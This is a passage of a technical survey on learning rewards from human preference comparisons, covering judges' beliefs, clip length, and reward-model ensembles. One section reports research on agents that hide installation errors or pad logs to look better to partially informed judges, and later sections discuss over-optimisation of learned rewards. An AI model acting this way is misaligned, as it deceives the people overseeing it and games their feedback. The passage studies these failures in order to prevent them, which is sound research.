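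Response times are another possible source. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) both assume that a judge gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. Evidence builds up faster when the gap in reward is larger. This model gives the Bradley–Terry formula for choices, but response times keep falling as the gap grows, even after choices become almost unanimous. A judge would decide about twice as fast at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 5. But watching the clips and pressing a button also take time, which could hide much of the difference.

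Neither prices nor response times can separate how likely a judge thinks a loss is from how large they think it would be. A judge who sees a 50% chance of a breakdown that costs 10 would pay 5 to avoid it, the same as a judge who is certain of losing 5, and both would answer equally quickly.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

If engineers do know what a judge believes, they can try to include it in the preference model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study judges who see only part of an episode. From an observation o, the judge forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of states s, and then compares the expected returns:

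$$P(o \succ o') = \text{logistic}\left( \beta \left[ \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s) - \sum_s B(s \mid o')\, G(s) \right] \right)$$

Here G(s) is the return of the full sequence, and β sets how consistently the judge chooses. A clip that ends at step 4 fits this description if we treat it as the whole episode with everything after step 4 hidden.

Standard training ignores the difference between what happened and what the judge saw, so the learned reward measures how good each episode looks. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. When a log doesn't mention a package, the judge cannot tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the judge is trusting enough, hiding any errors earns a better score than leaving them visible. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A sceptical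 judge suspects that the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to produce a long log, although the judge dislikes reading it.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes judges overestimate its return more, and so gets a better score. In overjustification, the agent sacrifices some real return and makes judges underestimate its return less. Lang and colleagues prove that if observations contain no randomness, a policy that wrongly looks best to the judges must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse to them.

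Modelling the judge's beliefs helps, but some ambiguity can remain. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all the choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its average under the judge's belief is 0 for every observation, and some reward function could produce it. Suppose the judge thinks a neglected machine breaks half the time, and the engineers know this. The choices show that the future after skipping is worth −5 on average. A breakdown could be worth −10 and an uneventful run 0, or a breakdown −20 and an uneventful run +10. If 15% of machines really break, skipping is worth −1.5 in the first case and +5.5 in the second, so the best action changes.

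Engineers can rule out the second case by assuming that quiet steps score 0 whenever they occur. The penalty for a breakdown is then 5 divided by 0.5, or 10, even though no clip showed one. Belief and penalty are no longer confounded, because the engineers have supplied the belief.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated versions of the installation examples. Standard training found the best policy in none of them. Training that included the judge's beliefs found it in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck, because the choices had not determined which policy was best.

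They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return, provided that no ambiguity remains. The size of the resulting error depends on the case. If the judge actually assigns a breakdown a probability of 0.5 and the engineers assume 0.45, they estimate its cost at 11 instead of 10. If the judge assigns it 0.1 and the engineers assume 0.05, they estimate its cost at 20 instead of 10.

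Nobody has beliefs about every possible sequence of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs about a few features instead. For the machine, the features could be the number of services and the number of breakdowns. The return is a weighted sum of the features, and the judge's choices identify the weights if the judge's beliefs about the features vary enough from one observation to the next. Beliefs about breakdowns vary if, for example, the judge thinks skipping a service makes a breakdown more likely. If the judge has never thought of breakdowns and no clip shows one, the judge's choices don't depend on the weight on breakdowns and can't identify it.

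Lang and Forré also show that engineers don't need the judge's exact features if their own can represent everything the judge's can. They propose getting such features from a large pretrained model but haven't tested this.

### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

So far, every judge has had some reward function in mind. But a group's preferences can go round in a circle even if each member has a consistent ranking, and so can one person's if they prefer whichever option is better on two of three criteria. No reward function fits a circle. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, therefore replace the reward with a preference margin M(x, y), which states how strongly a judge prefers step x to step y. Each step consists of a state and an action. A reward function can reproduce the margins only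 if they add up:

$$M(x, z) = M(x, y) + M(y, z)$$

They call the resulting problem a Markov decision contest. They compare two policies by drawing a random step from the long-run behaviour of each and averaging the margin between the two steps over such draws. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on this average. In one of their tasks, a simulated walker can be tall, fast or stable. Tall beats fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats tall. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. If the three margins are equal, the best-fitting reward gives all three the same score. It therefore rates a walker that is always tall as highly as the optimal policy, although a walker that is always stable would beat the tall one.

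Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if every policy in a contest settles into a single pattern of long-run behaviour, the contest has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. They also show that a computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Their practical algorithm scores each step against random steps from the current policy, adds up the scores of the steps that follow each action, and makes actions with high totals more likely.

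A breakdown loses to almost any other step, and this sum carries the loss back to the decision at step 0, so late consequences can affect early actions without a reward function. In simulated tasks lasting up to 2,048 steps, one version of the algorithm learned faster than an earlier preference-based method on seven of eleven standard tasks and on both tasks with circular preferences. It learned more slowly on one standard task. The earlier method receives one preference signal per episode and spreads it evenly over the steps. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged their own signal over longer stretches, performance fell in most tasks.

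The margins have to measure strength of preference, and choice probabilities do this poorly. Suppose the 100-step machine task repeats forever and 15% of neglected machines break. Services then occur in 1% of steps under the servicing policy, and breakdowns occur in 0.15% of steps under the skipping policy. Measured by reward, servicing loses 0.01 per step and skipping loses 0.015. But if the margin is the logistic choice probability minus one half, a service loses to a quiet step by 0.23 and a breakdown loses by 0.5, so skipping wins despite its lower reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by fitting the margin inside the logistic function, so that with ideal data the margin equals the difference in rewards.

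Their results don't settle whether people can supply the right margins when outcomes come late. In all the experiments, computer programs defined the preferences, and each preference compared two single steps. If judges never see a breakdown, the contest has no margin for it. If they include forecasts in their margins, the algorithm sums both the forecasts and the outcomes, so it counts the same loss repeatedly. The theorems also exclude permanent breakdowns. If breakdowns were permanent, a policy of always servicing would keep a working machine running but could not repair a broken one, so the policy's long-run behaviour would depend on the machine's starting state.

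## How long the compared clips should be

A clip must start at step 0 and last at least 21 steps to show both the servicing decision and the breakdown. The table compares four clip lengths for judges who score clips by partial return. The last column assumes the judges watch 4,200 steps in total.

| Clip length | Chance of choosing servicing in the opening pair | Clips from a skipping episode that show the breakdown | Comparisons from 4,200 steps |
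|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 5% | 420 |
| 20 | 27% | 25% | 105 |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 26% | 100 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 100% | 21 |

Lengthening the clips from 5 steps to 20 reduces the number of labels by three quarters. More clips then show a breakdown, but the preference in the opening pair stays the same because both clips still end just before step 20. Making them one step longer would include that step and reverse the preference.

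Longer clips also make it harder to tell which step led to the preference. If judges prefer the 21-step servicing clip, the model learns only that its 21 rewards probably add up to more than the other clip's. A penalty at step 20 fits that preference just as well as an equal penalty at step 7.

Clips don't always have to be long enough to show a decision's consequences. Five steps can be enough if judges score outcomes and some clips show a breakdown, or if judges score decisions and understand the machine. Length matters most when judges forecast outcomes incorrectly. No fixed length is safe for every task, because a detour can always be longer than the clip.

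### Counting clips or counting steps

Christiano and colleagues tried the shortest possible clip, a single frame, on their simulated robots, using a program that compared true rewards to label each pair. Performance differed greatly from that with longer clips, and the team estimated that single frames would need far more comparisons to reach the same results. In general, they found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame.

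The researchers chose the clip length by timing the judges. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Above a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. This makes good use of the judges' time but ignores how long consequences take to appear, so it would give the same clip length for a machine that breaks at step 20 and one that breaks at step 2,000.

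Because judges also need time to understand the situation, lengthening the clips reduces the number of comparisons per hour by less than the step count suggests. Suppose a judge needs 2 seconds to get oriented and another 0.1 seconds for each step of clip length. An hour then yields 1,440 comparisons of 5-step clips or 878 of 21-step clips, which is 39% fewer. If the judge instead reviewed a fixed number of steps per hour, the longer clips would yield 76% fewer comparisons.

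Some very short clips are also hard to judge. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game confused people. When rewards are rare, short clips also produce more ties. If the clips are single steps from episodes in which the agent skips servicing, only about 2% of random pairs contain the breakdown.

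Knox and colleagues varied clip length more systematically in 30 small grid worlds, using clips of 1 to 20 random moves and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. Simulated judges chose by partial return or by regret, and the researchers fitted the matching model to each set of choices. They measured the relationship between clip length and performance with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if longer clips always do better and averages 0 if length makes no difference.

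| Judges | Average τ, partial return | Average τ, regret |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.80 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Logistic | 0.51 | 0.47 |

τ measures how consistently longer clips win, but not by how much. For partial return, the improvement was large with noiseless judges and smaller with logistic ones. For regret, the only significant improvement was too small to see in the plotted results. The machine suggests why. The opening skipping clip has a regret of 9 whether it lasts 5 steps or 21, so a longer clip gives a well-informed judge no new information about that decision.

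Longer clips also did somewhat better in a robotics experiment with *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers who weigh objectives differently. The experiment allowed 300 comparisons per teacher and tested clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps. Longer clips may have helped by giving the reward model more context, but the method still worked with shorter ones.

In both studies the number of comparisons was fixed, so judges with longer clips saw more steps in total. This favours long clips, so the results don't show which length is best when the judges' time is limited.

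The learning algorithm doesn't have to use the same clip length as the judges. Taranovic and colleagues trained an advantage function on 500 comparisons of 64-step clips, then used it to update the policy with pieces of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. The success rate fell each time the pieces got shorter. Cutting up long clips after people have judged them can therefore lose some of the benefit of showing people long clips.

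### An error bound with two terms

*SP3O*, by Assmus, Zhang and Ying, analyses the trade-off for a fixed number of steps watched. The judge in their analysis chooses much as in the bootstrapped-return model, but discounts the future and forecasts what will happen if the current policy continues. For a clip of L steps, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1} \hat Q(s_L, a_L), \qquad |\hat Q - Q| \le \nu$$

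Here Q is the true expected return from the last step onwards under the current policy, and $\hat Q$ is the judge's forecast of it. The forecast can be too high or too low by at most ν.

The method has no reward model. In each round, the current policy produces episodes, and the software cuts them into clips and pairs the clips. Judges vote on each pair several times. The inverse logistic function converts the share of votes into a difference in score, and the policy update makes actions from the higher-scoring clips more likely.

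Assmus and colleagues show that improving a policy on short clips also improves it over whole episodes, which isn't obvious. To do so, they define a segment problem, in which every clip is a small episode of its own. These episodes start wherever clips from the current policy start, and discounting gives later starting points less weight. The reward at the last step is Q, which stands for everything that would have followed.

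They prove that the policy gradients of the segment problem and the original problem differ only by a constant factor, so the same direction of change to the policy improves both fastest. This holds because each action has the same expected return in both problems, and the policy spends the same discounted share of its time in each state. The theorem requires the clips to come from the policy being updated and the last reward to be the true Q.

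Real judges give $\hat Q$ instead. If they watch N steps in total, the estimate of the policy's value in the segment problem is, with probability 1 − δ, wrong by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term is sampling error, which grows with L because longer clips mean fewer comparisons. The second term is the judge's forecast error, which shrinks as L grows because the forecast starts later and discounting gives it less weight.

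To see how the two terms trade off, suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 100. Suppose also that forecasts can be wrong by 20 and that δ = 0.05.

| Clip length | Weight on forecast error | Bound, 10,000 steps watched | Bound, 1,000,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 25.8 | 13.6 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 29.9 | 5.4 |

With the small budget, the shortest of these clips gives the lowest bound. With the large budget, sampling error hardly matters, and the longest clip is best. More labels can't remove the forecast error, so judges who forecast badly need longer clips however many labels are collected.

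The formula is less useful for choosing the machine's clip length. It applies the same maximum error ν at the end of every clip, but the error of a judge who has never heard of breakdowns grows as the breakdown approaches. This judge's forecast is wrong by 8.5 at step 4 and by 9.9 at step 19. Discounted back to step 0, both errors are 8.2. Longer clips therefore don't help this judge until they reach step 20, when the error disappears. The smooth decline in the table applies to tasks in which the judge's errors are about equally large everywhere.

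### Tests with a judge who knows the future

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots, with clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps. They compared it with three methods that also do without a reward model but use whole episodes. All the methods except ZPG showed the simulated judge the same total number of steps. The table shows how the average reward per step changed as episodes grew longer:

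| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

On each robot, at least one of the three clip lengths beat every rival when episodes were longest. An engineer who had to choose one length in advance might do worse. The comparison also excludes robots that often end an episode early, for example by falling over.

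In a second experiment, Assmus and colleagues varied the clip length from 5 to 40 steps on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried six viewing budgets, from a sixteenth to twice the original, and averaged 4,000 runs. The best length rose with the budget, as the bound predicts.

However, the judge in these experiments was a program that used the robot's actual future rewards instead of forecasting them. For each clip, it added the discounted rewards that the robot earned in the rest of the episode. A judge like this would account for the neglected machine's later breakdown even if the clip showed only the first five steps. The totals were noisy estimates of the expected return because the policy acts partly at random, but they were not distorted by false beliefs about the future, which are the main concern with delayed consequences.

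The program would sometimes have hidden the breakdown anyway, because when two clips ended at different distances from the end of their episodes, the judge looked ahead only as far as the shorter distance. If the opening skipping clip were paired with one that ended ten steps before the end of an episode, the judge would look only ten steps ahead from step 4 and miss the breakdown.

The experiment also used far more labels than people could supply. With 1,000-step episodes, the judge watched 90,000 steps in each of 100 rounds. At five steps per clip, that is 9,000 pairs per round, and the program collected 50 votes on each pair, or 45 million votes in total. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using rules or AI judges.

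They also trained a language model, GPT-J, to write less toxic text, comparing single sentences instead of whole continuations. SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. When the continuations grew from 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to 256, SP3O reduced toxicity sooner, while the other two methods slowed down. Short clips should work well for this task because a program can detect toxicity in the sentence itself.

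### Clips that look alike

Another disadvantage of short clips is that small differences in quality have little time to add up. If one way of running earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, logistic judges pick the better 5-step clip 62% of the time and the better 50-step clip 99% of the time.

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people compare clips with similar returns. The researchers themselves labelled pairs of clips of simulated robots, with 60 pairs for each size of difference in return. Although they knew the tasks well, their choices matched the true return less often as the difference shrank. Every clip lasted 50 steps, or 1.5 seconds, so the experiment doesn't show how clip length affects accuracy.

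One remedy is to choose more distinct pairs. The robot first learns a range of behaviours, and the software then favours pairs from behaviours with different estimated returns. In a test with a simulated judge who guesses when two episodes are too close, the share of pairs the judge could tell apart rose from 24% to 46% for a running two-legged robot. For a walking four-legged robot, it rose only from 36% to 38%.

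This remedy wouldn't always help with late consequences, because the estimated returns cover whole episodes. The returns from servicing and skipping differ by 9 over an episode, but clips of steps 10–14 look the same under both policies.

Someone who prefers the clip with the lower true return isn't necessarily making a mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward shown on the screen. In some close comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect.

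Studies that vary the length of clips and measure how accurately people label them are hard to find. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls the choice of length challenging and suggests letting the judge or the agent adjust it during training. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) limited clips to 200 steps in a study where people rated a hopping robot. The researchers considered 50 steps too short to judge the behaviour and thought that much longer clips would make reward learning harder, but they did not compare the accuracy of ratings at different lengths.

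Psychologists have compared short and long videos directly, but with a different measure, agreement between raters. In *Reliable and Valid Coding of Thin Slices of Video Footage*, raters scored how sensitively mothers responded to their children. Their agreement was 0.56 for full videos and 0.57 to 0.61 for short excerpts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, everyone who watches only the first five steps of the machine might wrongly agree that skipping the service was better.

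### Comparing whole episodes

The longest possible clip is the whole episode, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues for using it. If two episodes start in the same state and end in the same state, and nothing in the environment is random, partial return and regret give the same preferences. Both episodes have the same start value and the same end value, so these cancel in the comparison and leave only the rewards in between.

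Comparing whole episodes was especially convenient for the researchers because their judges were simulated. Regret would have been a more realistic basis for labeling short clips, but calculating it took too much computation in their tasks. With whole episodes, they could add up the true rewards instead.

Human judges would have had much more to watch. The episodes lasted 100 steps in a grid world, 192 in a pandemic simulation, 300 in a traffic simulation and 5,760 in a simulation of insulin treatment. At the playback speed Mu and colleagues used, watching two insulin episodes in a row would take nearly six minutes, compared with three seconds for two 50-step clips. A chart of blood sugar would be quicker to read, but the judge would then depend on whoever chose what it showed.

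The researchers suspect that some of the noise in their results came from the difficulty of assigning credit over whole episodes. Their method reduces this difficulty by starting from a hand-written reward and learning only a correction to it. It discourages changes to episodes that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. When that reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased toward lowering the worse episode's score instead of raising the better one's. This bias works best if hand-written rewards usually score episodes too high, so the method relaxes both restrictions as training goes on.

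If the machine's owner writes a reward of −1 for servicing and forgets about breakdowns, the hand-written reward ranks skipping above servicing, but judges who compare whole episodes prefer servicing. The correction lowers the score of the skipping episode, although the label doesn't show which of its 100 steps deserves the penalty. Without discounting, the agent will service the machine wherever the penalty is placed, as long as it applies only to the skipping episode and totals more than 1. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 2 is enough if it is applied at step 20 but not at step 80.

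## Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well but put the penalty for skipping a service at different steps. An engineer who trains only one of them won't notice. An ensemble is a group of reward models fitted to the same comparisons, or to resampled versions of them. Engineers usually treat the reward as uncertain wherever the members disagree, but when consequences arrive late, disagreement reveals only some of the models' errors.

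### Building an ensemble

Training every network in an ensemble in exactly the same way would produce identical networks, so something in the training has to vary. Christiano and colleagues varied the data by training three networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. Such a sample leaves out about 37% of the comparisons on average and repeats some of the others.

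Different random starting weights or a different order of training examples can be enough to make reward models disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

Ten complete language models are expensive to train and run, so many designs share one large network and vary only a small part of it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty:

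| Design | What varies | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads | Small networks on top of a frozen language model | 20 |
| Several adapters | Small sets of extra weights throughout the language model | 8 |
| Dropout | Which inputs to the last layer are switched off at random | 20 |
| Bayesian linear head | Nothing; a formula gives the uncertainty of a single layer | 1 |

Sharing a network saves computation but limits what disagreement can measure. All twenty heads receive the same summary of each input. If that summary is identical for a breakdown and a quiet step, each head must give both the same score, so the spread between heads is the same for both.

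Members can also become too similar during training. *RewardUQ* penalizes its heads for moving far from their random starting weights, which helps keep them different. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, train drones to perform aerobatics. Before each round of reward training, they restart the ensemble member that did worst on the newest comparisons. They also add a loss term that keeps the average spread near a chosen target. This term prevents the members from converging on the same predictions, but the chosen target then partly determines the absolute size of the spread, so differences in spread between steps are more informative than the size itself.

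### Rewards, differences and probabilities

Suppose three members score the two opening clips of the machine as follows:

| Member | Servicing clip | Skipping clip | Difference | Probability of choosing servicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | 9 | 10 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The ensemble members make identical predictions about the judges' choices, but their scores for each clip have a standard deviation of 5. The comparisons don't determine the constant added to each member's scores, and these constants happened to differ after training. The spread in raw scores is therefore arbitrary and doesn't measure uncertainty.

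*RewardUQ* calls centring the scores a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The loss for its ensembles includes a term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards 0. Christiano and colleagues normalised each member's output separately before averaging. But giving every member the same standard deviation makes a member that scores servicing at −1 and a breakdown at −10 indistinguishable from one that scores them at −2 and −20, even though the two predict different choice frequencies.

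Even after scores are centred, ensemble members can disagree widely on them while nearly agreeing on choice probabilities. Suppose three members all score a quiet clip 0 but score a clip of the breakdown −8, −10 and −15. The differences between the two clips have a standard deviation of 3.6, but the predicted probabilities of choosing the quiet clip are all above 0.999, with a standard deviation of 0.0002.

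The tiny spread in probability is more useful for choosing the next question, because another comparison of this pair would almost certainly favour the quiet clip and the engineers would learn very little from it. The spread in scores matters more when deciding whether to service the machine. If 11% of neglected machines break, the expected loss from skipping service is 0.88, 1.10 or 1.65, depending on the ensemble member. The loss from servicing is 1, so skipping is better under one member's scores and servicing is better under the other two.

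*RewardUQ* calculates bounds on the choice probability from bounds on each reward. The reward bounds are the mean score plus or minus a multiple of the spread. It then compares the highest plausible score for one response with the lowest plausible score for the other. The resulting probability bounds can be too wide, because there may be no ensemble member that gives both extreme scores.

### Disagreement and noise

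Even a perfect reward model cannot predict every choice. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the labels that would remain after unlimited data, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. If member m predicts that a judge will choose servicing with probability $p_m$, the variance of the next label splits into these two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_m \text{ across members}}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

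Here $\bar p$ is the members' average prediction. Two ensembles of four members can have the same average for very different reasons:

| Members' predictions | Total variance | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For the upper row, another label would change nothing, because the members all predict that judges are evenly split. For the lower row, it would favour two of the members over the other two. Information gain measures this effect as the uncertainty of the members' pooled prediction minus their average uncertainty about the answer. It is 0 bits for the upper row and 0.53 bits for the lower one.

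Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the model's inputs. If half the judges are mechanics who choose servicing and the other half choose skipping, an ensemble trained without the judges' identities can only treat the split as noise. Adding the identity of the judge who labelled each pair as an input would make most of that noise predictable.

The usual model gives each response a fixed reward and treats only the judge's choice as random. Some researchers also treat the reward as random and estimate its variance separately. *RewardUQ* explains that this extra noise flattens the logistic curve, which moves predictions towards 0.5. A wide reward distribution from such a model may therefore reflect disagreement among judges, which more labels won't remove.

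### Choosing queries, exploring and playing safe

Christiano and colleagues sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent judges the pairs on which the predictions of the three ensemble members varied most. To test this method, they ran one version that chose pairs at random and another that chose pairs at random and used a single network instead of the ensemble. They averaged five runs per robotics task, with 700 artificial labels each, and three runs per Atari game, mostly with 5,500 labels each. Results were mixed, and in some tasks choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random.

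They called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. One problem may be that three members give a poor estimate of spread. If their predictions follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about half, so picking the top tenth of these estimates selects partly for chance error. Some versions of the method also count only which clip each member prefers. They treat predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 as the same disagreement as 0.1 and 0.9, although the information gain for 0.49 and 0.51 is only 0.0003 bits.

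Disagreement can also guide exploration. Merk and colleagues add a random positive bonus to the reward at each step. The bonus averages about 0.8 times the ensemble's standard deviation, so the agent seeks out situations in which the members disagree. On a simulated walking task with 1,000 artificial comparisons, they added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Method | Best score, average of three runs |
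|---|---|
| Standard preference learning | 719 |
| With uncertainty in the preference model | 778 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 829 |
| With restarts of the worst member as well | 815 |
| True reward | 931 |

Runs of the three new versions varied by 43 to 66 points, so the contribution of the bonus alone is uncertain. On a simulated drone, the complete method reached 88.4% of the performance obtained with a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for the standard method.

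In the machine example, a bonus of this kind would reward the agent for causing a breakdown. Suppose the members' scores for a breakdown average −2 with a standard deviation of 3. The average bonus is then 2.4, which raises the score to 0.4. With the bonus, skipping service scores higher than servicing, so the agent lets the machine break, and the breakdown can appear in the next batch of clips. This is a sensible way to learn in a simulator, but the owner of a real machine might not accept the breakdown.

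Pessimistic optimisation makes the agent avoid uncertain rewards. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the spread in the ensemble's estimates from each reward. Banerjee and colleagues instead take the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting policy and multiply it by the variance of each response's estimated reward, so the policy moves less towards responses whose scores are unreliable.

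They illustrate the idea with three possible responses, the worst of which has the least reliable score. In 1,000 simulations, a policy that ignored the variance did worse than choosing uniformly at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took the variance into account. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, 80 times with each method, using an ensemble of ten reward models and treating a separate reward model as the true standard. The results varied less with the variance-aware method. The two methods may also have differed in how strongly they held the policy to its starting point overall, which could explain some of the reduction in variation.

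Staying close to the starting policy is safe only if that policy is safe. If it usually skips maintenance and it is uncertain how bad a breakdown would be, a stronger penalty for changing the policy makes the agent keep skipping maintenance. Subtracting the ensemble's spread from the reward for a breakdown would instead push the agent towards doing the maintenance.

### Over-optimisation

Pessimism is one defence against over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real performance falls. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward tends to find behaviours that the reward model overrates. Suppose it chooses among 1,000 equally good behaviours, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 3.2 on average.

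If each member's error has a standard deviation of 3.2, averaging five members with unrelated errors reduces it to about 1.4. If half of the error variance is common to all members, averaging five reduces it only to 2.5, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 2.3. If all members make the same errors, averaging leaves it at 3.2.

The two best-known studies of ensembles for this purpose, both from 2023, found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. They are *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal). *Helping or Herding?* also found that ensembles don't eliminate the problem. Optimising against one reward model did not necessarily improve the score from another trained on the same data, so the models made some different errors, which averaging could reduce. But they also had similar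 error patterns, which the language model could still exploit.

Ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained language models generalised better than those whose members differed only in the random seed of the final training stage. Both did better than a single reward model. This fits the arithmetic above, since members that share a pretrained network may share more errors.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation ensembles require or make their members more diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several approaches, including a shared network with many heads, ensembles of adapters, and reward models that send different inputs to different specialised modules. One earlier comparison found adapters more effective against over-optimisation than linear heads. Another approach averages the parameters of several trained models into a single network. This reduces the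 computation needed for each reward and makes the reward more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but it leaves no separate members whose disagreement can be measured.

### Ensembles and their rivals in 2026

*RewardUQ* trained each of its four designs on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons between language-model responses. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the two designs that needed the most compute stopped at 4 billion. A prediction counted as confident if the plausible ranges for the two responses' rewards did not overlap. The ranking score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident wrong ones.

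The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads after training on one of the datasets. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of design. Designs with a frozen language model did much better if that model had already been trained to predict preferences, on about 26 million comparisons. With an ordinary language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the model itself. Larger models brought diminishing gains, apparently because overconfidence lowered their scores.

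The study measured the reward models' predictions on a fixed test set and did not train a policy with any of them. A reward model with reliable uncertainty estimates on RewardBench may still fail when an agent learns to exploit its weaknesses.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, worked with robot clips and far fewer labels. Their method first trains one network briefly on eight comparisons, records how its weights change, and uses that record to build a 200-dimensional space of plausible weight changes. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates a probability distribution over that space. The researchers can draw any number of reward models from the distribution without training each one.

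They compared the new method with a five-member ensemble and three other methods on 12 simulated tasks, using 50-step clips and 60 further comparisons per task. A program supplied the labels, some of them deliberately wrong. The new method predicted held-out choices better than the ensemble over the course of learning. It also ran about five times faster, partly because it learned only from the newest label, whereas the ensemble retrained on all of them.

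Better uncertainty estimates did not clearly lead to better queries. Choosing queries by information gain instead of at random greatly improved the ensemble's learning. The new method's improvement was about a twelfth as large and not statistically significant, though it was already ahead after the first eight labels and so may have had less to gain. The agents trained on the different reward models performed about equally well in the end.

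A separate test varied the number of reward models. The table gives the typical probability that each method assigned to the choice actually made:

| Number of reward models | Subspace method | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The ensemble's disadvantage is smaller with 100 members than with five, but it grows again at 150, and each figure comes from only three runs. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of human annotators instead of a program, none of the methods predicted the annotators' choices well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences.

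*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction intervals instead of an ensemble, treating a wide interval as a sign that the reward is unreliable. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, such as the values below which 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings should fall, and the median is used as the reward. The researchers then use held-out ratings to set how wide the intervals must be to contain about 90% of the true values, a procedure called conformal prediction.

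To test these signals, they kept the half of the test examples that each method rated most certain and measured how much of the variation in ratings it predicted (R², where 1 is perfect):

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best rival method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
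| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The gains over the ensemble are substantial, but the gains over the best competing method are much smaller. R² is also an awkward measure here, because each method selects a different half of the data. On UltraFeedback, one competing method had a higher R² than another despite larger squared errors.

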